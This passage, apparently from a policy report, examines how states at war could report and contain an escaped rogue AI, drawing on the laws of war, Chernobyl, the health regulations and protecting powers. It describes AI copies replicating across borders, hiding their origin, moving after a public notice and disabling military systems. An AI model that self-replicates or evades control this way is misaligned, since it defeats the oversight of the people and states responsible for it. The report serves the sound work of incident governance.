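If B does not consent, the laws of war govern what A may do. A may attack an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A civilian server that runs a rogue AI does not help B's army, so A could not bomb it just for running the AI, however dangerous the AI was. Many data centers serve both civilians and the army. A could argue for striking those, but would still have to weigh the harm to civilians.

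Remotely deleting the rogue AI's copies is easier to defend legally. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of international law in cyberspace, disagreed over whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it counts as an attack. If it doesn't, most of the rules on choosing targets don't apply.

A could claim self-defence to justify acting against the copies in neutral C if C was unable or unwilling to stop them. Turkey has justified operations against armed groups in northern Iraq this way. Many states reject the doctrine. Even if accepted, it fits a rogue AI poorly, because self-defence requires an armed attack and it is unclear whether software that nobody directs can commit one.

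A state can plead necessity even if no one has attacked it. Necessity excuses breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. But it cannot excuse the use of force, and a state that contributed to the danger cannot rely on it. A might be excluded for that reason if its lax supervision let its company lose the AI, so B could have a better legal case than A for deleting copies in C.

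A might not need a legal excuse to quietly delete copies of the AI from C's servers. Britain holds that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids one state from entering another's computers, as long as it does not coerce the other state or use force. On that view, A would not need C's permission, though C would be entitled to complain about any damage. France, however, considers such intrusions a violation of sovereignty.

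As a neutral, C must not let either side wage war from its territory, so it would have to stop the copies if it learned that A's army was directing them. If nobody is directing them, neutrality law requires nothing of C, and the disputed due diligence duty applies instead. Under the Hague rules of 1907, a neutral need not stop warring states from using its telegraph and telephone lines, but any restriction it imposes must apply equally to both sides. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers rented compute. C would be safest if it closed infected data centers to both A and B and sent them the same evidence.

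## Deciding to disclose an accident: Chernobyl and the nuclear notification conventions

A government that has lost control of an AI will decide whether to warn its enemy long before a court could rule on whether it had to. The Soviet government faced a similar decision in April 1986, when a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine and the wind carried fallout to neutral Sweden and to NATO members. The Soviet Union and NATO were at peace but preparing for war, and warning other governments meant admitting a failure that they could use against Moscow.

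### From the explosion to the first statement

The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of translated Soviet records, shows how wrong the first reports to Moscow were. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The energy ministry then told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that crews were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant. Moscow sent a commission and soon learned that the accident was much worse. It evacuated Pripyat by bus on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, but still told no foreign government.

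By then the first contaminated air was over Sweden. Some of the country's 25 automatic radiation stations detected it on Sunday, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), but the institute didn't start gathering their readings systematically until Monday. An employee's shoes raised the alarm at about 7 a.m. on Monday (9 a.m. in Moscow), when they set off a detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm. Some accounts put this up to two hours later. The managers feared a leak of their own and sent about 800 people away, according to the Kyiv Post. Managers at Studsvik, a research centre down the coast, suspected one of their own laboratories.

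At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of air filters for detecting secret nuclear tests. The mix of radioactive substances in its latest Stockholm sample could only have come from a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had arrived from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The researchers had reported this by about 1 p.m.

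Swedish diplomats in Moscow spent the afternoon asking Soviet agencies about an accident and learned nothing. The state news agency TASS announced one at about nine that evening, Moscow time, roughly 67 hours after the explosion. (WISE International puts Radio Moscow's broadcast at eight.) In a few sentences, TASS reported that a reactor was damaged, the victims were getting help and a commission was at work. It did not say when the accident had happened, how much radiation had escaped or what neighbouring countries should do. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, nevertheless called the statement unprecedented.

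Sweden's questions probably hurried the announcement, although the Politburo was already discussing the accident that day. Its members did not yet know the full extent of the accident. Vorotnikov recorded in *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* that they heard the next morning that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed".

### Why officials kept the truth from each other

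Bryukhanov would have had to admit to the worst failure in his industry's history, and the ministry above him had strong reasons to pass on a reassuring account. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist at the party newspaper *Pravda*, later wrote to the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat had been obvious within an hour. Local officials did nothing because they were waiting for orders from Moscow, which was relying on false reports from the plant. The civil defence organisation pressed for prompt warnings, but the Communist Party and the KGB worried more about their own legitimacy.

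Soviet secrecy continued after the initial confusion had passed. A protocol in the National Security Archive shows that the Politburo's Chernobyl group approved one text for the leaders of capitalist countries and another for the leaders of socialist ones. On 8 May, with thousands of people in hospital, the health ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure tenfold. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who copied the secret protocols, argues that this explains why hospitals suddenly began discharging patients. A government that sets its own threshold for what counts as an accident can raise it to avoid acknowledging one.

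State A's leaders could be just as badly informed. An engineer who notices that copies of a model have escaped has to persuade a manager, who has to persuade the company's lawyers, before the government hears of it. American nuclear plants must report an incident to their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on its severity. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes similar deadlines for AI companies, along with telephone lines staffed day and night. Without such a rule at home, A could sign a treaty to warn B and still fail to warn it, because A's leaders had not been told of the escape.

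Moscow's fear that its rivals would exploit an admission was also realistic. Jack Matlock of the US National Security Council called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco". He advised against exploiting it too openly but saw ways to "capitalize on this indirectly". American intelligence analysts thought the official death toll of two was preposterous, although it was correct for the first day. After nearly three days of silence, the Soviet government was not believed even when it gave a true number. A would have the same trouble if it delayed telling B that only a few copies had escaped.

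### What the 1986 conventions require

Governments responded with two treaties under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety and inspection. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to give notice if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold. It covers reactors "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, transport, radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, and power sources in space.

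The state must "forthwith" inform the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, every country that the accident may physically affect, with no exception for enemies. This first notice needs only the nature, time and exact location of the accident. The state must promptly follow it with more information, including the "assumed or established" cause, the amount and composition of the release, weather data, radiation measurements and protective steps. It has to supply only the information it has at the time, so incomplete knowledge does not excuse it from reporting. It may mark information as confidential. Each party must keep a contact point available at all times.

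The second convention covers assistance. Any party may ask any other for help, even if the accident happened outside its own territory. The other state must answer promptly but can refuse. If it sends people, the requesting state has overall direction of their work on its territory. Under the same rule for an escaped AI, B could accept A's specialists without putting them in charge, though a state at war would more likely want their advice remotely.

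A state that breaks the notification convention faces no penalty. Another party may demand talks and, if these don't settle the dispute within a year, take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But states can opt out of both procedures, and the declarations attached to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* show that the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did.

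Governments agreed on all this quickly. The IAEA's board called for drafts on 21 May. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and finished both texts on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs at once.

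The drafters could build on guidelines that the IAEA had published before the accident. The Soviet government wanted to repair its reputation, and countries with reactors wanted to save their nuclear industry. One delegate told the IAEA conference that the industry's future was at stake. The drafters also saved time by leaving out what they could not agree on. Italy objected that states should report every accident, including those with purely domestic effects. India wanted nuclear weapons covered but signed anyway.

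An AI treaty might well have to wait for a disaster, as the nuclear notification conventions did. Two governments already at war could not expect even five months to be fast enough, so they would need to have the treaty text, or at least a one-page form for a first notice, ready before an accident.

### Notification since 1986

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the notification convention. Japan began reporting to the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The content of its reports was less reliable. Many of the plant's instruments had lost power, so its operator, TEPCO, was partly guessing. Japan rated the accident 5 on the seven-point international scale a week later and raised this to 7 only in April. TEPCO confirmed in May that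 fuel in three reactors had melted, and admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". When TEPCO released contaminated water into the sea in April 2011, South Korea complained that it had received no advance warning.

Sometimes the source state never gives notice. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's nuclear company denied any accident. The amounts in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that they fell below the convention's threshold for notification. Measurement alone therefore doesn't force a state to admit an accident, particularly when that state judges whether the leak matters.

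The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on notification between enemies. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, Ukraine told the IAEA that armed forces had seized the Chernobyl site. On 4 March it reported that a fire had broken out after fighting at the Zaporizhzhia plant and that radiation levels were normal. Once Russian forces controlled the plant, Ukraine's regulator had trouble communicating with its staff there. The IAEA has kept a team at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022. Russia has also told the agency about drone attacks on its nuclear plants.

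So two enemies can keep sending safety reports through a third party during a war. But Ukraine and Russia have mainly reported damage that each blames on the other, which does neither of them any harm and may win sympathy abroad. Neither has had to announce a large release caused by its own mistake. A would be disclosing its own mistake, which is much harder.

### What outsiders could measure of an escaped AI

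Sweden could trace the fallout without Moscow's cooperation because its composition showed that it came from a reactor, and the wind showed roughly where the reactor was. An escaped AI leaves much poorer evidence of its origin. Hugging Face's investigators had the attacking agents' traces on their own servers and still could not tell which model the agents were using. An AI's route is also hard to trace. Air and colleagues had a model copy itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, where the machine would have recorded an intrusion from Finland rather than Canada.

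Outsiders could detect some signs of a rogue AI. Security firms run decoy computers that attract intruders, public software repositories keep records of uploads, and many cryptocurrency payments are visible to anyone. Utilities know how much electricity a data center uses. These sources might show neutral State C that something was spreading and buying compute, but they would not show that nobody controlled it. C would also need people to watch the data. After Chernobyl, Sweden's stations recorded the radioactive cloud for a day before anyone acted on the readings.

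The developer holds the best evidence of lost control. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, worked through ten incidents to see whether proposed reporting rules would catch them. They found that, for most types of incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it does harm, and that developers have the least institutional incentive to report it. Some existing rules make this worse by requiring a report only after damage has occurred. Under California's AI safety law, for example, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only once it has led to death, injury or property damage.

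Secrecy is therefore a better bet for A than it was for the Soviet Union. Let $D$ be the cost to A of admitting the escape, $E$ the cost if others expose it after A has kept quiet, $q$ the probability of exposure, and $H$ the damage to A that B's help would prevent. A does better by disclosing if

$$D < qE + H$$

Once the Chernobyl cloud had crossed the border, $q$ was close to 1. Suppose exposure would harm A twice as much as an admission, and B's help is worth nothing. A should then disclose only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%. If B's help would offset half the harm of the admission, the threshold falls to 25%. Better monitoring by neutral states raises $q$, and a promise by B not to exploit a prompt warning lowers $D$. For diseases, $D$ includes the trade and travel bans that can follow honest reporting.

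Unlike fallout, a rogue AI with internet access could also read a public notice and move its copies off the machines the notice named. A would therefore have a legitimate reason, which the Soviet Union lacked, to keep part of its warning confidential. That would make it harder for B to tell whether A was being cautious or hiding something.

### Whether a military exemption would empty an AI treaty

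The notification convention doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Accidents involving them fall outside its list of facilities and activities, so states "may" report them but don't have to. India's delegate, Raja Ramanna, attributed the omission to opposition from some countries' defence services (IAEA, *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting*, 1987). India signed because all five recognised nuclear-weapon states had promised to report such accidents anyway. Britain put its promise in writing. In 1996 a British minister told parliament that no accident with a British nuclear weapon had ever required a warning to a foreign government, and that the terms of Britain's separate agreements on the subject were classified (Hansard, 1996), so outsiders have little to judge the promise by.

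The Soviet Union did give notice of one military accident almost at once. In October 1986, a week after it signed the convention and before the convention took effect, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire in the Atlantic and sank. The IAEA's director told the United Nations that Moscow had informed the agency immediately. This is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because the US Navy patrolled those waters and the convention, which covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", seems to include submarine reactors anyway. Russia said little about the device involved when an explosion during a weapons test near the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists in August 2019. Several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the organisation that watches for nuclear tests, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

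Exempting weapons did limited harm to the nuclear convention, because the largest stocks of radioactive material that could escape by accident are in reactors, which it covers. For AI, the same exemption could exclude most of what matters. An army and a company may run identical copies of a model, and a government at war could declare any escaped system military if its escape was embarrassing. The AI most able to break into foreign networks may well be one that an army trained to do so. Gomez and colleagues' test checks for legal exclusions before it checks for loss of control, and it discarded a case of military targeting software at the first of these steps. The test follows the military exclusions in existing law and adds none of its own, so it would discard an army's runaway AI in the same way.

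A treaty could avoid this by making the duty depend on whether anyone can still stop the AI, regardless of who owns it. If A has ordered its agents to stop and some are still running abroad 24 hours later, A would have to give notice. The notice would list the affected machines and ways to disable the agents. It could leave out the agents' mission and targets, how A built them, and who launched them and why. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely establish it early on.

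Generals would still object that even a bare notice reveals a secret weapon, and that they might regain control of it on the second day. They may well get their exemption, as the defence services did in 1986. Negotiators should then at least ask for written pledges like Britain's and for a narrow definition of "military" that a government cannot widen after an escape. The US–China channel announced in September 2026 has no public definition of an incident and no stated rule on military systems.

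## Getting states to report: disease outbreaks and the International Health Regulations

The nuclear conventions let a government decide whether an accident was serious enough to report. The International Health Regulations, which bind 197 parties, give more power to an outside body, the UN's World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO can collect evidence of an outbreak from sources other than the government concerned, question that government, and warn other countries if that government won't cooperate. An AI treaty could give a neutral body similar powers over State A.

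### SARS and the failure of the old rules

When an unknown pneumonia appeared in southern China in November 2002, the International Health Regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty under the regulations to report the new disease, later named SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), and the World Health Organization could not publish what it learned without China's consent. The reporting system was already moribund by the 1970s, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard University.

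A system that scans online news for WHO picked up signs of an influenza outbreak on 27 November 2002, according to Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*. WHO asked the Chinese government for details, but it dismissed the request. In late January 2003, an expert report on the disease, marked "top secret", reached Guangdong province's health bureau, but for three days nobody authorized to open it was at work. WHO asked again on 10 February, after a series of Hong Kong media reports. This time China confirmed an outbreak but said it was under control.

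Later that month a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Vietnam, reported a suspected new contagion on 28 February. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 15 weeks after the first signal.

In early April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals were treating far more SARS patients than the health ministry had admitted for the whole city. Those hospitals did not report to the civilian authorities. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor, and raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339. If A's army kept its AI incidents from the civilian ministries in the same way, A's government could send B a report that it believed was complete but that left out most of the copies.

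### The procedure since 2005

Governments adopted new regulations in May 2005, and these took effect in June 2007. They cover any event that might endanger health in other countries, whatever its cause. The text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) lays down the following procedure:

1. The government assesses the event with a "decision instrument" in Annex 2. It must always report four diseases, for which WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* provides definitions: smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and any new type of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it may well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these is yes,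 the government must report.
2. It notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office that it keeps reachable at all times. It then sends case numbers, laboratory results and other details as they come in.
3. WHO also looks at unofficial reports, for example from doctors and journalists, and may keep a source confidential if it has good reason. A country that finds an imported case should tell WHO within 24 hours.
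4. WHO puts an unofficial report to the government concerned and asks it to verify the facts. The government has 24 hours to reply and to hand over whatever information is available.
5. WHO offers help with assessing the risk. If the government refuses, WHO may tell other countries what it knows, provided the risk is large enough to justify this.
6. WHO's director-general decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". A committee of experts, at least one of them nominated by the affected country, gives its advice. If the director-general and the government still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes to the committee, and the director-general then decides. Any recommendations that follow are not binding and lapse after three months unless WHO extends them.

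None of Annex 2's questions is about who caused the outbreak, so A could answer similar questions about an escaped AI well before it knew how the AI had got out. The question about trade also makes the risk of trade restrictions, a government's main motive for hiding an outbreak, a legal ground for reporting it.

But the 24 hours begin only when officials finish their assessment, and the regulations allow 48 hours to assess an urgent event. A lawful report can therefore come three days after the first alarm. Political approval may take up some of that time. In Britain, the health ministry must approve the report of even a confirmed case of a disease on the mandatory list, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

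A government that reports an outbreak early may gain some time before travel bans begin, because WHO must generally keep an official notification confidential until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that local control is likely to fail. The government doesn't get that time if a newspaper exposes the outbreak first. Reporting a rogue AI early would rarely give A this advantage, because copies in several countries would meet the exception for international spread from the start.

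### The first weeks of COVID-19

The new procedure had its hardest test in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019 the city's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notice leaked. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a statement on the commission's website and a mailing list for disease specialists. The Chinese government had not notified WHO. WHO asked for verification on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January, a day late, reporting 44 cases. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

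Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about then, but the authorities did not release the result. A team in Shanghai published a sequence without permission on 11 January, and officials closed its laboratory the next day. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided over whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January.

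WHO published its first notice about the outbreak on 5 January, five days after the first signal, compared with 15 weeks for SARS. Unofficial sources therefore revealed the outbreak quickly, but they could not show how easily the disease spread, because China had nearly all the patients and samples. WHO also had a reason not to press China too hard, since it needed Beijing's permission to send investigators. A neutral body that discovered escaped AI copies would depend on A's logs in the same way.

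### The 2024 amendments and the states outside them

Governments revised the regulations again in June 2024. If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now warn other countries. The earlier wording was "may". Governments "should" also keep WHO informed of events they cannot yet assess. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. They add no penalty for hiding an outbreak.

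The 2024 changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries. In a 2026 WHO presentation, *Update from the World Health Organization*, Shideed and Barragán Montes counted 184 parties that had accepted them. Nine others were still using the previous version, including the United States, Israel, Italy and Argentina. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia were using an older one because they had also rejected amendments from 2022. The 2024 changes were due to take effect for these four in September 2026 unless they objected by March.

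The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the US health department (HHS), blamed WHO's mishandling of COVID-19 and its failure to show that it was independent of its members' political influence. A country can be a party to the regulations without belonging to WHO, and WHO's presentation still listed the United States as one, so it may still have a duty to report. But a government is unlikely to tell an agency much if it thinks the agency favours its rival, and two states at war would both look for signs of such favour.

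### Why governments hide outbreaks

A government that reports an outbreak is harmed immediately, while most of the benefit goes to other countries, which gain time to prepare. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 25 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa that evening, and dozens of countries followed within days. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples taken before the announcement, so South Africa had faced the bans because its scientists were the first to look carefully.

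WHO can recommend against such bans but cannot prevent them. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) found that close to 25% of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites a higher figure for Ebola, with over 30% of governments violating the travel recommendations. Worsnop argues that declaring an emergency can itself provoke barriers, because it draws attention to the disease without doing more to deter bans. PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats* notes that the three countries worst affected by Ebola consistently downplayed it.

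States could also report late because their health systems are too weak to detect outbreaks. Worsnop tested this explanation in *Concealing Disease* (2019), using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that unwillingness to report causes delays as well. If so, better detection equipment alone would not make governments report promptly.

The consequences of reporting meningitis in Africa changed twice. After a 1987 outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Fewer countries reported meningitis after the first change, and more did after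 the second. Other things changed in Africa over those decades, but this fall and rise is what one would expect if governments were responding to the consequences of reporting.

Ge used WHO's outbreak bulletins on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 to study what happened when WHO gained the power to publish without a state's consent. Ge measured political isolation by how differently a country voted from the United States at the UN. After the reform, reporting by countries isolated from the United States rose relative to reporting by countries that voted more like it. Ge found no such rise for countries isolated from China or Russia. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the estimate is more than four times as large in the fullest version of the analysis as in the simplest.

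In Ge's explanation, outsiders hesitate to cut off a country whose economy and politics are closely tied to their own. Let $\alpha$ measure those ties, from 0 (none) to 1. Once outsiders are sure that an outbreak is severe, they choose

$$\text{bans} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{help} = \frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ reflect how costly bans and help are to the outsiders. A country with $\alpha = 0.5$ suffers half the bans of a country with no ties and gets one and a half times as much help, so it has good reason to report. The country with no ties reports only if it expects WHO to reveal the outbreak anyway.

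States at war are about as isolated from each other as states can be, so this result is encouraging for a neutral body with the power to publish. Ge assumes, though, that the agency can detect outbreaks by itself. WHO often can, because sick travellers turn up in foreign hospitals, but nobody runs a comparable system for detecting escaped AIs.

Officials lower down face the same choice on a smaller scale. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 disease investigators from 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them. Half said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, 43% said the same of fear of punishment or blame, and 39% of pressure not to report. One interviewee described a province that would not tell the central government about a chikungunya outbreak because the head of the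 provincial hospital would have been in trouble. Another described confirming and responding to an outbreak first, then writing to WHO a week or two later. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that A's government may have to reward its own engineers for reporting so that it has something to tell B.

### When a state does better by reporting

The disclosure rule for nuclear accidents, $D < qE + H$, also works for outbreaks, with $D$ the cost of admission, $E$ the cost of exposure, $q$ its probability and $H$ the value of help. The complication is that bans follow however the news gets out. Let $L$ be the loss from bans and $P$ the extra penalty for having hidden the outbreak, such as lost trust. Then $D = L$ and $E = L + P$, and the rule becomes

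$$qP > (1-q)L - H$$

The left side is the expected penalty for being caught. The right side is the net loss from reporting, which is the harm from bans the state might have escaped by keeping quiet, minus the value of the help it would have missed.

Suppose bans would cost 10 (in billions of dollars, say), the penalty for hiding is 5, and foreign help is worth 1. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is 1.5 and honesty costs an extra 6, so the state hides the outbreak. If better surveillance raises the chance to 70%, the expected penalty is 3.5 and honesty costs only 2 more, so the state reports. The two options are equal at 60%. Changing the other numbers moves this threshold:

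| Change | Bans | Penalty for hiding | Help | Chance of detection above which reporting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| Double the penalty for hiding | 10 | 10 | 1 | 45% |
| Halve the bans | 5 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| Quadruple the help | 10 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| Halve the bans and quadruple the help | 5 | 5 | 4 | 10% |

The numbers in the table are invented, but the direction of each change fits the evidence from meningitis. The table also leaves out a drawback of heavy penalties. A government that has already hidden an outbreak for a week will be penalized for the delay if it reports, so it has a stronger reason to keep hiding the outbreak. A treaty on AI could reduce the penalty for states that report late but before anyone catches them.

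Bans are a harder problem for AI than for most diseases. Containment might require cutting A off from foreign networks, so other countries could not promise to leave A connected. They could instead promise to keep essential traffic such as payments and medical data moving, and to restore the rest once the copies are gone.

### Influenza in 1918 and a state at war

The influenza pandemic of 1918 began during the First World War and killed perhaps 50 million people. Doctors recorded early cases at an American army camp in Kansas in March, and troopships probably helped carry the disease to Europe. Armies on both sides fell ill. Censors and patriotic editors in the warring countries kept most of this out of the newspapers. Newspapers in neutral Spain reported the epidemic freely from May, including the king's illness, so the disease became known as the Spanish flu.

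The generals had some reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew how many men were sick could choose when to attack. Erich Ludendorff, who directed Germany's offensives that year, complained that influenza had weakened his troops. But each army could see from its own hospitals that the disease was everywhere, so secrecy probably hid less from the enemy than from the public. In Philadelphia, newspapers refused to print doctors' warnings against a parade to sell war bonds. About 200,000 people attended the parade on 28 September, and more than 12,000 of the city's residents died of influenza in the following weeks. In Britain, the government's senior medical officer, Arthur Newsholme, drafted public advice in the summer and withheld it. He later said the needs of the war had justified the risk of spreading infection.

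In 1918, a government that reported its influenza cases honestly to its enemies would have received almost no help in return. No treaty required countries to report influenza, no agency could publish the figures for them, and neither side had a vaccine or drug that worked. Governments' silence in 1918 therefore shows what they do at war when $H$ is close to zero. With a rogue AI, $H$ could be large, because only B can easily remove the copies on B's machines.

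Suppose that A is at war and reporting would reveal that the AI has disabled A's air-defence network. A suffers a military loss of 20 if B finds out. The other values stay at 10 for the bans, 5 for the penalty and 1 for the help. A would then lose 29 by reporting (30 less the help) and 35 if exposed, so it should report only if the chance of detection is above 83%. A notice that lists infected civilian servers and leaves out the air defences might reduce the military loss from reporting to 5. The threshold would then fall to 40%, or to 14% if B's help were also worth 10. Military secrecy need not rule out a report if A can warn B about the copies without revealing which military systems they have disabled. B may still guess, especially if A's radars have stopped transmitting.

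A could also wait until the weakness has passed. If A needs ten days to repair its air defences and the chance of detection is 5% a day, it has about a 60% chance of getting through them unnoticed. A's generals would find that tempting. But if the AI's copies double every day, there will be about a thousand times as many by the end. A's leaders would have to weigh an immediate, familiar military danger against a much less familiar one that is still growing. The British and American governments faced a similar choice during the 1918 influenza pandemic, and they chose to keep the war going. In October 1918 President Wilson took his army chief's advice and let crowded troopships continue to sail for France, although soldiers were dying of influenza on board.

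If B has already found copies of the AI on its own servers, A gives away less by admitting the problem, so B could make a report more likely by telling A what it has found. Threatening A with punishment would achieve little, since B is already doing A as much harm as it can. Neutral states have more influence, because A still needs their trade and their data centers.

Neutral states may also hesitate to report. If C were the first to announce that escaped copies were running in its data centers, customers might leave and both sides might suspect that the AI had escaped from C in the first place, much as Spain was blamed for an epidemic that it had only reported. WHO can keep a source confidential, and a body for AI incidents could give C some protection by doing the same. This would work best if several neutral countries had found copies, since A could otherwise easily work out which one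 had reported them.

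## Reaching the enemy: neutral intermediaries, protecting powers and incident channels

If A decides to warn B, the warning needs a sender with the authority to speak for A, proof that the AI did not forge it, a path that avoids the networks the AI has reached, and a recipient in B with the authority to act on it. An embassy would normally supply most of this. Enemies that have closed their embassies can instead use a protecting power, which international law defines as a neutral state that both sides accept to look after one side's interests with the other.

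### How enemies appoint a protecting power

Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, protecting powers help apply the rules on wounded, captured and interned people, and check that the warring states obey them. Each appointment needs the consent of the state that wants protection, its enemy and the neutral state. State A might choose Switzerland to act for it in State B, while B chooses Brazil to act for it in A.

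Additional Protocol I of 1977 tries to keep the appointment of protecting powers from stalling. Each side must designate one without delay. If they fail to, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers its help. It may ask one side to list at least five states it would accept as its representative, and the other to list at least five it would accept in that role. Both lists are due within two weeks, and the ICRC then approaches a state that appears on both. If there is still no protecting power, the ICRC or another impartial organisation can offer to act as a substitute, again only with both sides' consent. The United States, Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan have never ratified the protocol.

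If a rogue AI's copies doubled every day, there would be about 16,000 times as many by the time the lists were due two weeks later. So A and B would have to choose their protecting powers before they needed to send a warning.

A protecting power's delegates may visit prison camps, talk to prisoners without witnesses, pass documents between the two governments and suggest a meeting on neutral soil. The Geneva Conventions assign them no tasks involving computers. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is a better legal basis for an AI warning. It lets a state that has broken off relations entrust its interests to any third state the other side accepts. This mandate covers ordinary diplomatic business and applies in peace as well as war.

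Switzerland represented 35 states during the Second World War. Since 1949, by the usual count, enemies have appointed protecting powers under the Geneva Conventions in only five conflicts: Suez in 1956, Bizerte (between France and Tunisia) and Goa in 1961, India and Pakistan in 1971, and the Falklands in 1982. Some of these appointments were incomplete or disputed. Governments often deny that they are at war, or fear that an appointment would amount to recognising the enemy, although under Additional Protocol I it would not.

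The warring states may also run out of neutrals that both accept. In August 2022 Ukraine agreed that Switzerland should represent it in Moscow. Russia refused because it no longer considered Switzerland neutral after the Swiss joined the European Union's sanctions. A neutral that cut off A's networks to contain a rogue AI could lose A's trust in the same way.

The ICRC has filled much of the gap. It visits prisoners, traces missing people and carries family messages in many wars, generally under its own humanitarian mandate rather than as a formal substitute for a protecting power. Its access to prisoners depends on the state holding them, and Ukraine has complained that the ICRC could not reach most of its captured soldiers.

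### The Falklands and Tehran

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain broke off diplomatic relations. Switzerland then represented British interests in Buenos Aires, and Brazil represented Argentine interests in London. Both acted as protecting powers without being formally designated under the Geneva Conventions.

Britain sent Argentina a warning through the Swiss, who could deliver it but could not ensure that both sides interpreted it the same way. Britain had announced an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands. On 23 April it told Argentina through the Swiss embassy that it might also treat threatening ships and aircraft outside the zone as hostile. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing 323 people. Britain cited its warning in defence of the attack, while critics argued that the zone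 had implied that ships outside it would be safe.

The surrender came through a more direct route. From 6 June a Spanish-speaking British officer, Rod Bell, called the Argentine garrison on a radio frequency that doctors on the islands used for medical consultations. For eight days the Argentine naval officer who was listening did not have permission to answer. He replied on 14 June, when a local doctor, Alison Bleaney, urged him to, and the fighting ended that day.

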